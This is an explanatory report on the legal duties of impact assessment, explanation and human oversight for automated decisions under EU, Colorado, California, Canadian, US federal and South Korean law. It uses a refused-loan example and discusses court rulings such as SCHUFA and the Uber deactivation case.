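# Impact assessments, explanations and human oversight for automated decisions: what the laws require, where the duties conflict, and whether human review works

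## Background: three duties placed on organisations that automate decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or materially shapes. Banks, employers, insurers and benefits offices use such software to score people, rank them, or flag cases for closer review. Laws in Europe, North America and Asia place three kinds of duty on organisations that use it. The organisations must assess the system's likely effects before using it, make sure a human can change the decision, and explain the decision to the person it concerns.

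These laws rest in part on the expectation that a person placed between the software and the applicant will catch the software's mistakes. Evidence can show whether human review corrects automated decisions, and under what conditions.

### One refused loan

A person applies to a bank for a loan. A model trained on the repayment records of earlier borrowers scores the application, and a clerk sees the score and refuses the loan.

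The duty to assess applies before any of this happens. An impact assessment is a written analysis, usually done before a system is used, of whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The bank, for instance, would have to ask whether the model gives lower scores to people who have a short credit history because they are new to the country. European law has two kinds of impact assessment. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers risky processing of personal data. Certain deployers of AI, including banks that score credit, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

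The duty of human oversight applies while the clerk has the file. Human oversight means any arrangement by which people monitor, check or can stop an AI system. The clerk provides this oversight if the bank allows its clerks to lend despite a poor score and gives them information besides the score.

Once the clerk has refused, the bank owes the applicant an explanation and, under several laws, a second look by a person.

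An impact assessment should prevent harm by finding a model's weak points while the bank can still fix them or drop the model. An explanation lets the applicant understand the refusal and contest it. Human oversight is meant to correct errors and keep someone responsible, so that the bank cannot answer a complaint by blaming the computer. In practice, the duties depend on one another. A clerk who does not know that the model is weak on short credit histories will not know which scores to doubt, and an applicant who does not know why the bank refused has little to put in an appeal.

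### Providers and deployers

The score usually involves two organisations. The provider (called the "developer" in some US laws) develops the AI system or puts it on the market. The deployer, which is the bank in the loan case, uses the system in its own work. The provider knows what data went into the model and where it performs badly, while the deployer knows the applicant, sets the cut-off below which clerks refuse loans, and receives the complaints.

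The provider and the deployer each hold only part of the knowledge about a system, so lawmakers make the provider pass some of its share on. Colorado's 2026 statute on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires a developer to give deployers a statement of the system's intended uses, the categories of data behind it, its known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review. A developer that withholds information the deployer needs for its own disclosures must tell the deployer so.

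A bank may also build its own model, in which case the EU AI Act treats it as both provider and deployer. Colorado's definition of a developer excludes an organisation that builds a system for internal purposes and does not offer it to anyone else, so the same bank would only be a deployer there.

### When software decides and when it advises

A decision is "solely automated" if no human had a real part in it. A refusal clearly qualifies if a bank's website issues it as soon as the applicant's score comes back. If a clerk is involved, the software formally only advises. But a clerk who refuses everyone below the cut-off without opening a file has no real part in the decisions, because the outcomes would be the same without the clerk.

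Laws differ in which automated decisions they cover. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. California's privacy regulations similarly cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. In the wording quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, substantially replacing human decision-making means using the technology's output "to make a decision without human involvement".

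Involvement has a test of its own in California, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, must weigh it alongside whatever else bears on the case, and must have the power to decide differently as a result. A clerk who meets all of these conditions takes the loan outside the state's rules on automated decisions. The regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, confirmed this reading when it answered public comments on its draft: the duties to give notice, access and an opt-out attach only to significant decisions without human involvement. (Many bank loans escape for another reason, since California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs.)

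Colorado's statute is broader. It covers technology whose output people use to make, guide or assist a decision, if that output "materially influences" the result. To meet this test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. If the score materially influenced the loan refusal, the statute applies whether or not the clerk opened the file.

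In California, having a competent reviewer frees a business from duties, while in Colorado a refused applicant can ask for access to one. Neither state's definition depends on whether the reviewer gets more cases right than the software would alone.

### Three ways to keep a person involved

The phrase "human oversight" covers arrangements that differ in when the person acts and in what the person can see.

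With a human in the loop, a person such as the loan clerk must act before each decision takes effect. This takes time, so as the number of applications grows, the bank must either hire more clerks or give each file less attention.

Under monitoring with power to intervene, the software grants and refuses loans by itself while a supervisor watches the results and can pause the system, change the cut-off or pull out individual cases. The supervisor might well notice that refusals in one district doubled overnight, but would almost certainly miss an error in a single case, such as the model processing one applicant's monthly income as a yearly figure.

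Review on request begins only when the person affected asks for it. The reviewer has a single contested file and, often, the applicant's own account of what went wrong. Colorado gives people a right to this review after an adverse outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Review on request misses errors that nobody contests. Applicants who do not know that software played a part will seldom request a review, and those who receive a loan the bank should have refused do not appeal.

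An organisation can combine these arrangements. In the loan case, the lender may use all of them, with a clerk at the desk, a risk department watching the refusal rate, and an appeals officer.

A person in any of these roles may or may not be able to change anything. Meaningful human review is review by someone with the authority, information, training and time to reach a different result. Colorado's statute sets a similar standard. It requires that the reviewer have authority, training and access to information about the output, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. It has no requirement about time.

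That last condition guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. In the loan case, the clerk refuses the loan, perhaps without having looked at the payslips in the file, which show a higher income than the one used to calculate the score.

### The main laws and their dates

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to organisations that process personal data, and it contains both the DPIA requirement and the rules on solely automated decisions. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems by their use and sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to government departments but not to banks. It requires departments to complete an impact assessment, which determines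 how much human involvement and explanation a system needs.

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 act that never took effect. The new, narrower act keeps the explanation and review duties, but the legislature dropped the earlier act's annual impact assessments and general duty of care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The statute covers decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending court challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start date.

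The detailed Colorado rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The state's draft kept the January start date. The attorney general offered instead to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise would not be binding.

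California's regulations contain all three duties. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses had to begin risk assessments by 1 January 2026 and must meet the requirements for automated decisions from 1 January 2027. They must send the agency a summary of their assessments and an attestation that they completed them by 1 April 2028. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules cover only businesses that have annual revenue of roughly 28 million dollars, handle the data of 100,000 or more consumers or households, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado, by contrast, has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

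In the EU, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, set two later dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) summarises these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Loan scoring belongs here, under essential services.
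- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

The legislators said they postponed parts of the Act because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The postponed parts include both the oversight requirements and the FRIA.

The high-risk rules may take much longer to apply to systems already in use. A system that was on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union also clarified that one unit lawfully marketed before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A bank that buys an established scoring product in 2028 could therefore use it outside the high-risk rules for as long as the provider does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits offices, must comply by 2 August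 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The GDPR applies to the bank in the meantime. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending that law too, in a separate measure (the GDPR omnibus proposal). White & Case reported in July 2026 that Parliament and Council were still negotiating it.

### What kinds of evidence exist

A reviewer overrides the system by departing from its output. An override is correct if it removes an error and wrong if it creates one. For example, a clerk who lends to a low-scoring applicant is correct to override the system if the applicant repays and wrong if the applicant defaults. Human review improves decisions only when the correct overrides outweigh the wrong ones, and researchers, auditors and judges have examined in different ways whether this happens.

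| Kind of evidence | What it can show about the loan | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of explanation methods | Whether the reasons given for a score match what the model computed, a property known as faithfulness | Whether the clerk or the applicant can use those reasons |
| Calculation | How accurate the clerk must be, and on which cases, for overrides to reduce errors | Whether real clerks are that accurate |
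| Controlled experiments | Whether seeing a wrong score causes people to decide wrongly | Whether people behave the same way at work, with real stakes and a queue of files |
| Records of deployed systems | How often clerks depart from the score in real cases | Often, whether they were right to |
| Audits and surveys of compliance | Whether banks carry out and publish what the law demands | Whether compliance protects applicants |
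| Official inquiries | How an error got past everyone in one organisation, from documents and testimony | How common such failures are, since inquiries follow disasters |

Experiments have an advantage over workplace records because the researcher can choose cases whose right answer is known. A bank mostly cannot, because it learns which of its borrowers defaulted but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A wrongful refusal therefore doesn't appear in its records unless somebody complains. A low override rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. Clerks may almost never depart from the model's score because the model is excellent, or because they have stopped opening the files.

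## What the laws require in an impact assessment

The laws on impact assessments differ in who must write one, what it must contain and what happens if the result is bad. An EU bank that scores loan applicants with AI will have to prepare both a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the AI Act and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the GDPR.

### Which deployers owe a FRIA

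The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, the European Parliament introduced the requirement in June 2023. *Article 27* of the adopted Act places the duty on some deployers of high-risk systems. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry out a FRIA before they first use such a system, unless it is for critical infrastructure. The duty also covers any deployer that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

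The bank in the loan case must therefore carry out a FRIA. A private manufacturer that uses AI to rank job applicants doesn't have to, even though hiring is also a high-risk use.

The assessment has six required items:

| Required item | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | The model scores each application for a consumer loan, and a clerk sees the score and decides |
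| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every working day for the three years of the contract |
| (c) The categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect in this context | All applicants, and especially recent immigrants and young adults, who have short credit histories |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed | The model may underrate people who repaid earlier loans abroad, so that the bank wrongly refuses them |
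| (e) How the deployer implements human oversight, following the provider's instructions | Clerks may lend despite a poor score and must check payslips if the credit history is short |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The risk department can suspend the cut-off, and an appeals officer re-examines contested refusals |

How well the bank can answer item (d) depends on the information it has. If the provider never measured the model's accuracy for applicants with short credit histories, the bank can name the risk but can't say how large it is unless it runs its own tests. Item (e) requires a description of the oversight, which the bank satisfies by writing down what clerks may do. It does not have to show that clerks ever depart from the score or that they are right when they do.

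Item (f) covers what happens after something has gone wrong. None of the six items requires the bank to reduce a risk below a given level before it starts using the system, although other parts of the Act require the provider to manage risks during development.

A deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA in similar cases, or on an assessment the provider has made. It must update the information if it "considers" that one of the six items has changed. A bank that starts using the same model for mortgages would clearly have to revise item (a). The duty is less clear if the provider retrains the model and one group's scores drift down, because the bank has to notice the drift before it can consider anything changed.

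When the assessment is complete, the bank must send the results on a filled-out template to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor. The bank doesn't have to wait for a reply, and the authority does not approve the assessment. Deployers may be exempt from notifying if an authority has allowed a system onto the market urgently, for instance for reasons of public security.

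### How the DPIA differs

The duty to carry out a DPIA applies more widely. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, any organisation must carry one out if its processing of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, whether or not it uses AI. The article's list of cases that always qualify includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, if the organisation uses it to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The word "solely" does not appear there, so the bank must carry out a DPIA even if a clerk carefully examines every file. The manufacturer that ranks job applicants will usually have to carry one out too.

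The DPIA overlaps with the FRIA, but their contents differ. In a DPIA, the bank must describe the processing, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. It must also assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which the FRIA's six items leave out. For the loan model, the bank would have to explain why it needs, say, three years of account transactions when one year might be enough. It must consult its data protection officer if it has one and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned. The FRIA covers harms that have little to do with how the bank handles data, such as the effect on a district where the bank rejects most applicants.

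The largest difference is that only the DPIA requires consultation with a regulator when high risk remains. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, a bank whose DPIA shows a high risk that it cannot mitigate must consult the data protection authority before it begins the processing. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six weeks. It can also use its other powers, including a ban on the processing.

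This safeguard depends on the bank's own judgement of how much risk remains after mitigation. If the bank concludes that its clerks will catch most wrongful refusals, it can record the remaining risk as acceptable and does not have to consult anyone.

### Reusing a DPIA, and the missing template

Under the original AI Act, where a DPIA already met some of the FRIA's obligations, the FRIA was to "complement" it. This did not make clear whether a deployer had to write the shared parts again. The AI Omnibus replaced paragraph 4 of the article, so a deployer may now either cross-refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or include the relevant parts in the FRIA.

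This saves the bank work on items (a) and (c), because its DPIA will already describe the scoring process and the applicants. The permission covers only obligations that the DPIA has met, so the bank would still have to write about any harms its DPIA did not consider. However, a supervisory authority that receives a template full of cross-references would have to obtain the DPIA before it could judge the assessment.

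Some organisations had already merged the two assessments. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page combined form from Catalonia, opens with one description of the project, the AI system and the parties involved, followed by separate tests for whether the organisation needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA.

The Omnibus also rewrote paragraph 5, on the official template. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps supervise the Act, must develop a questionnaire that allows for the cross-references. As of early December 2026 it has published only a draft. The Commission announced the draft on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* and invited comments until 15 January 2027. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft. The questions follow the order of the six items, and a draft explanatory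 notice covers matters such as which deployers must carry out an assessment and when. The AI Office is also looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the duty to carry out an assessment applies from 2 December 2027.

The Act does not prescribe a way to rate how serious a risk is. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out key elements for a model template two years before the official draft. A trade press article, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), describes a method now available to researchers with EU funding. It rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately. It uses no numeric scores, and a good result on one right cannot offset a bad result on another. Deployers should not mistake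 such advice for the law; *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which the Commission's research department issued in May, carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance.

### Canada's questionnaire and score

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that produces a numerical score, and the score determines which safeguards a department must put in place. The duty applies even if the software only assists an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

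The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in the version dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. (The Secretariat sets management rules for the federal government.) The calculation has four steps:

1. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 points and questions about the impact on people up to 52. The remaining points come from the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.
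2. The answers to the mitigation questions add up to a mitigation score of at most 77. They concern matters such as consultation, data quality, privacy, audit trails and recourse.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Below 80%, it deducts nothing.
4. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, falls into one of four impact levels.

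Suppose a department plans to score applications to a federal loan programme, and its answers give a raw score of 90 out of 169 (53%), which puts the system at Level III. The department has 62 of 77 mitigation points (80.5%), so it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result is 76.5 (45% of 169), which lowers the system to Level II. With 61 mitigation points (79.2%), the department would have deducted nothing and the system would have stayed at Level III.

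The level matters a good deal. The table combines the current score bands with requirements from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Level | Score | Can the software decide alone? | Staff training | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | Yes | None | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Yes | Documentation | No special approval |
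| III, high | 51–75% | No, a person must make the final decision | Documentation and courses | The deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | No, a person must make the final decision | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The directive requires peer review by at least one qualified expert starting at Level II, and by at least two at Level IV. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior accountability and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The current questionnaire instructions still tie the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

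In the loan programme, one mitigation point determines whether a person must make the final decision on each application. The same deduction can move a system with a raw score as high as 149 from Level IV to Level III, so that it no longer needs ministers' approval. A department gets the deduction only if it reaches 80%, so improving from 40% to 75% does not lower its score.

Another weakness in the instructions is that officials must select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On a risk question this makes the system look safer, so a department that knows little about a model it has bought could get a lower impact level than one that has studied its model closely.

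Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and they publish the final results. A low score may bring few requirements, as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used on employment insurance work show. Under an older questionnaire, the system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. It received no deduction, so its final score was also 30, which placed it at Level I. At that level, the department did not have to get a peer review or notify the people concerned.

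Readers who compare published results need to check which version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* produced them. An earlier edition had a maximum raw score of 126, so 70 points put a system at Level III, whereas the same score now puts it at Level II. A score of 60 is Level II in both editions.

### California, US federal agencies and South Korea

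California's privacy regulations require businesses above the size thresholds described earlier to conduct a risk assessment for any activity that presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy. The regulations list these activities, which include selling personal information, processing sensitive information, and using automated technology for a significant decision such as hiring.

California's rules on automated decisions do not apply when a competent person reviews the decision. An employer with such a reviewer can therefore avoid having to assess its hiring software for automating decisions, but it may still have to assess the software for another reason, such as its processing of health data. In the EU and Canada, adding a reviewer does not remove the duty to assess.

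A business must complete the assessment before it starts a new activity. For activities already under way on 1 January 2026, it has until 31 December 2027. It must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The summary it owes the privacy agency in 2028 consists mainly of the number of assessments and the categories of personal information involved. The agency and the attorney general can demand the full reports, and the business must supply them within 30 days.

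US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must document the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, and the potential effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and the agency must record that it accepts the remaining risk.

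The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put this and several other minimum practices in place and required them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, names loan screening as a use of high-impact AI. A company that offers a product or service with high-impact AI must "endeavour" to assess its effects on fundamental rights in advance, which is a much weaker duty than the European one. Government bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed. This gives a company that supplies a ministry a commercial reason to assess its product, but a private bank has no such incentive.

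### Colorado's repeal

Colorado came closer than any other American state to requiring a FRIA from private businesses. Its 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. Deployers would have had to analyse the known and foreseeable risks of discrimination, describe the data and the performance measures, and explain how they monitored the system after launch. The attorney general could have requested the assessments. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt.

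The legislature first postponed the act from February to June 2026, and then repealed it in May, before any deployer had to comply.

Opponents objected mainly to the cost and uncertainty. Governor Jared Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations, warning that it created a complex compliance regime and that separate rules in each state would hold back innovation. Business groups argued that the definitions were vague, so companies would have to spend money on lawyers and paperwork for systems that had harmed nobody. A deployer that buys a finished product also has few ways to test it, and a yearly assessment does little to change that.

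Consumer advocates and trade unions defended the duty because the people affected by the decisions cannot do this work themselves. A refused applicant sees only their own refusal. If a model underrates everybody with a short credit history, each refusal may look reasonable, and only someone with all the files can see the pattern.

The defenders seem right about what the repeal removed. Colorado's new act keeps explanations and human review after an adverse outcome, but both apply to single cases, and neither requires the deployer to look for patterns across cases. The 2024 act never took effect, so it produced no evidence on whether its yearly assessments would have found such patterns, or on its benefits and costs more generally. The discussion of compliance audits covers whether organisations elsewhere carry out their assessments properly.

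EU legislators heard similar complaints but made milder changes. In the Omnibus, the EU called the burden of complying with the AI Act "heavier than expected". It kept the FRIA but postponed it and reduced the amount of writing it requires.

### Who sees the result, and who can stop the system

| Regime | Who must assess | Who sees the result | Can a bad result stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
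| EU FRIA | Public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scorers, life and health insurers | The market surveillance authority; for public authorities, also a summary in an EU database | Not by itself |
| EU DPIA | Any organisation whose data processing is likely to pose a high risk | The data protection authority, if high risk remains or if it asks | Yes, the authority can ban the processing |
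| Canada's questionnaire | Federal departments | The public | At Levels III and IV, if the deputy head or the Treasury Board withholds approval |
| California's risk assessment | Businesses above the thresholds | The privacy agency receives a summary, and the full report on request | The business itself weighs risks against benefits |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Reviewers inside the agency; the public sees summaries of waivers | Yes, if the agency declines to accept the risk; non-compliant systems must stop unless the agency grants a waiver |
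| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that offer high-impact AI, as a duty to make an effort | Nobody outside the company by default | Not by itself |

In South Korea, the company that offers the product or service writes the assessment. In the other regimes, the organisation that wants to use the system writes it. This is partly sensible, because a bank, for example, knows its applicants and procedures better than a supervisor does. But the power to stop a system then often depends on what the organisation admits about it. A European data protection authority hears about a risky loan model before launch only if the bank concludes that its safeguards are inadequate, and Canadian ministers vote on a system only if the department's own answers put it at Level IV.

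Publication is a partial remedy. A Canadian researcher or journalist can read a department's answers and dispute them, whereas an applicant to a European bank has no right under the AI Act to see the bank's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Under the California regulations, the goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. But the public doesn't get the full report, which an outsider would need to tell whether a business had weighed the risks and benefits honestly.

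## What the laws require of human oversight

A bank's impact assessment describes how its clerks oversee the loan model. Other rules determine whether the bank needs a clerk, and what that clerk must know and be able to do. Some of these rules require a person to be involved before a decision takes effect, while others require it only after the applicant complains.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

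The wording suggests a right that each person has to claim. Europe's data protection authorities have instead treated it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody objects, and the EU Court of Justice confirmed this reading in 2023. The prohibition has three exceptions:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation.
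- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent:** the person has explicitly agreed.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision instead, that law sets the safeguards, so Article 22 does not itself guarantee a human reviewer. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

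Article 22 does not define human intervention. Under guidelines the authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added. The authorities also interpret "necessary" in the contract exception strictly. Full automation is not necessary if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive method available, though an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift them. A bank that already employs loan clerks would therefore struggle to use the exception for refusals issued by its website.

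### When a credit score is itself the decision

The Court's 2023 judgment, case C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

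The Court asked whether there was a decision, whether it was solely automated, and whether its effects were significant. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA produced the score by profiling, without human involvement. On the effects, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court concluded that calculating a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

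The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then have no duties to the applicant under Article 22, and the lender could not explain the calculation because it had never seen it.

The judgment places duties on SCHUFA, which has no contact with the applicant. SCHUFA needs its own exception for its scoring. The Court doubted that the German statute on credit scores provided a valid one, but left that point to the German court. It did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for these duties to apply. It also did not decide the case of a bank that builds its own model. That case involves no third party and so no comparable gap, and the main issue would probably be whether the bank's clerks take a real part in the decisions.

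### Token reviewers at Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what it means for a person to play a real part in a decision. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal whom it accused of fraud. Its software flagged suspicious patterns, and employees on a risk team then looked at the flagged accounts. Uber argued that these employees made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

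The appeal court found that the human contribution to Uber's decisions was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had or how much they influenced the outcome, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before cutting off their access. On the same day, the court also ruled that drivers were entitled to information about automated decisions at Ola, a rival ride-hailing company that used software to score drivers for fraud.

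The Uber ruling matters for the loan clerk because it required the company to prove that its reviewers affected decisions. Uber could show that it had a team and a procedure, but it lacked evidence of what the team did in individual cases. The financial stakes have since grown. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an 825 million euro fine against Uber.

### What the AI Act adds

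Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems even if a person makes every decision, and they divide the duties between provider and deployer. From December 2027, these rules will apply to loan scoring alongside the GDPR.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must build in measures where this is technically feasible, and identify others for the deployer to put in place. How far these go depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

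- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

For the loan model, the provider might show the clerk which applications have too little credit history for a reliable score, and include a button that sends those applications to manual assessment. The item on automation bias is weaker than the others because it only concerns awareness. A provider could try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning, and the Act sets no test of whether clerks who have read the warning accept fewer wrong scores.

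Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Only the support requirement could cover time. A clerk with two minutes per file arguably lacks support, but the Act does not set a caseload or a minimum time per file. The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

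The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which is identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This would include a stadium comparing visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans, but not a phone checking its owner's face, because one-to-one verification has a separate definition.

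Before the stadium acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. If each wrongly accepts one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one false match in 25. The gain is smaller if the same features mislead both of them, as may happen when two faces look alike. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum include some of the uses in which a false match does the most damage, but the rule doesn't apply in those areas where a second verifier is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

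### Colorado's definition, part by part

The EU rules leave the content of a review mostly to guidelines and courts, while the Colorado General Assembly wrote it into the statute. Meaningful human review is review by an individual whom the deployer designates and who meets every condition in this table:

| Condition | What it could mean for a refused loan | What the statute leaves open |
|---|---|---|
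| Authority to approve, modify or override the decision | The appeals officer can grant the loan | Whether the clerk who refused the loan may also review it |
| Considers relevant, available primary evidence | The officer reads the payslips as well as the score | Whether the bank must collect evidence it does not yet have |
| Training to conduct the review | A course on how the model works and where it is weak | How long the training lasts and what it covers |
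| Does not default to the system's output | The officer forms a view of the case and can give reasons for it | How anyone would detect defaulting |
| Information about the output's intended use, material limitations and categories of inputs | The officer knows that the model is unreliable for short credit histories | How detailed the information must be |
| Information about the principal factors behind the output | The officer sees that a short history and a high card balance lowered the score | How the bank gets this from an outside developer |

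The condition on primary evidence is probably the most useful. An officer who sees only the score and the factors behind it can judge whether the reasoning looks plausible, but needs the payslips to discover that the model used the wrong income.

The last condition can be hard to meet in practice. The documentation that developers must give deployers, described earlier, does not expressly have to include the principal factors behind an individual score, and the act protects source code, model weights and other trade secrets. A bank that buys its model may need a contract that gives its officers access to those factors, because without it they will not meet the definition.

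The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A lender with a handful of contested refusals each month could hardly claim that reviewing them costs too much, but one that makes thousands of very small loans might argue that a proper review costs more than the loan would earn. If regulators accepted that argument, the right would be weakest for applicants for small loans. The attorney general must adopt rules on this part of the act by 1 January 2027, which could settle the question.

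The limit does not apply to the instructions for correcting personal data, which the bank must provide on request. However, the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have a wrong income figure corrected, but needs the review to have the refusal reconsidered.

Someone who receives a sham review cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The act treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms. It also exempts most healthcare providers' decisions about patients.

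### California, the United Kingdom and Canada

California's conditions for human involvement, described earlier, concern the reviewer's understanding of the output, analysis of other information and power to decide differently. They overlap with Colorado's list, but Colorado requires training, whereas California requires that the reviewer actually know how to use the output. If a bank's clerks have taken a course but still misread a score of 40 as a 40% chance of default, the bank has trained them but fails California's test. California has no express rule against defaulting to the output, but the duty to analyse other information partly serves the same purpose, since a clerk who just copies the score into the decision does not meet it.

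The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, allow most decisions with significant effects to be solely automated, as long as the organisation informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older, stricter approach now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

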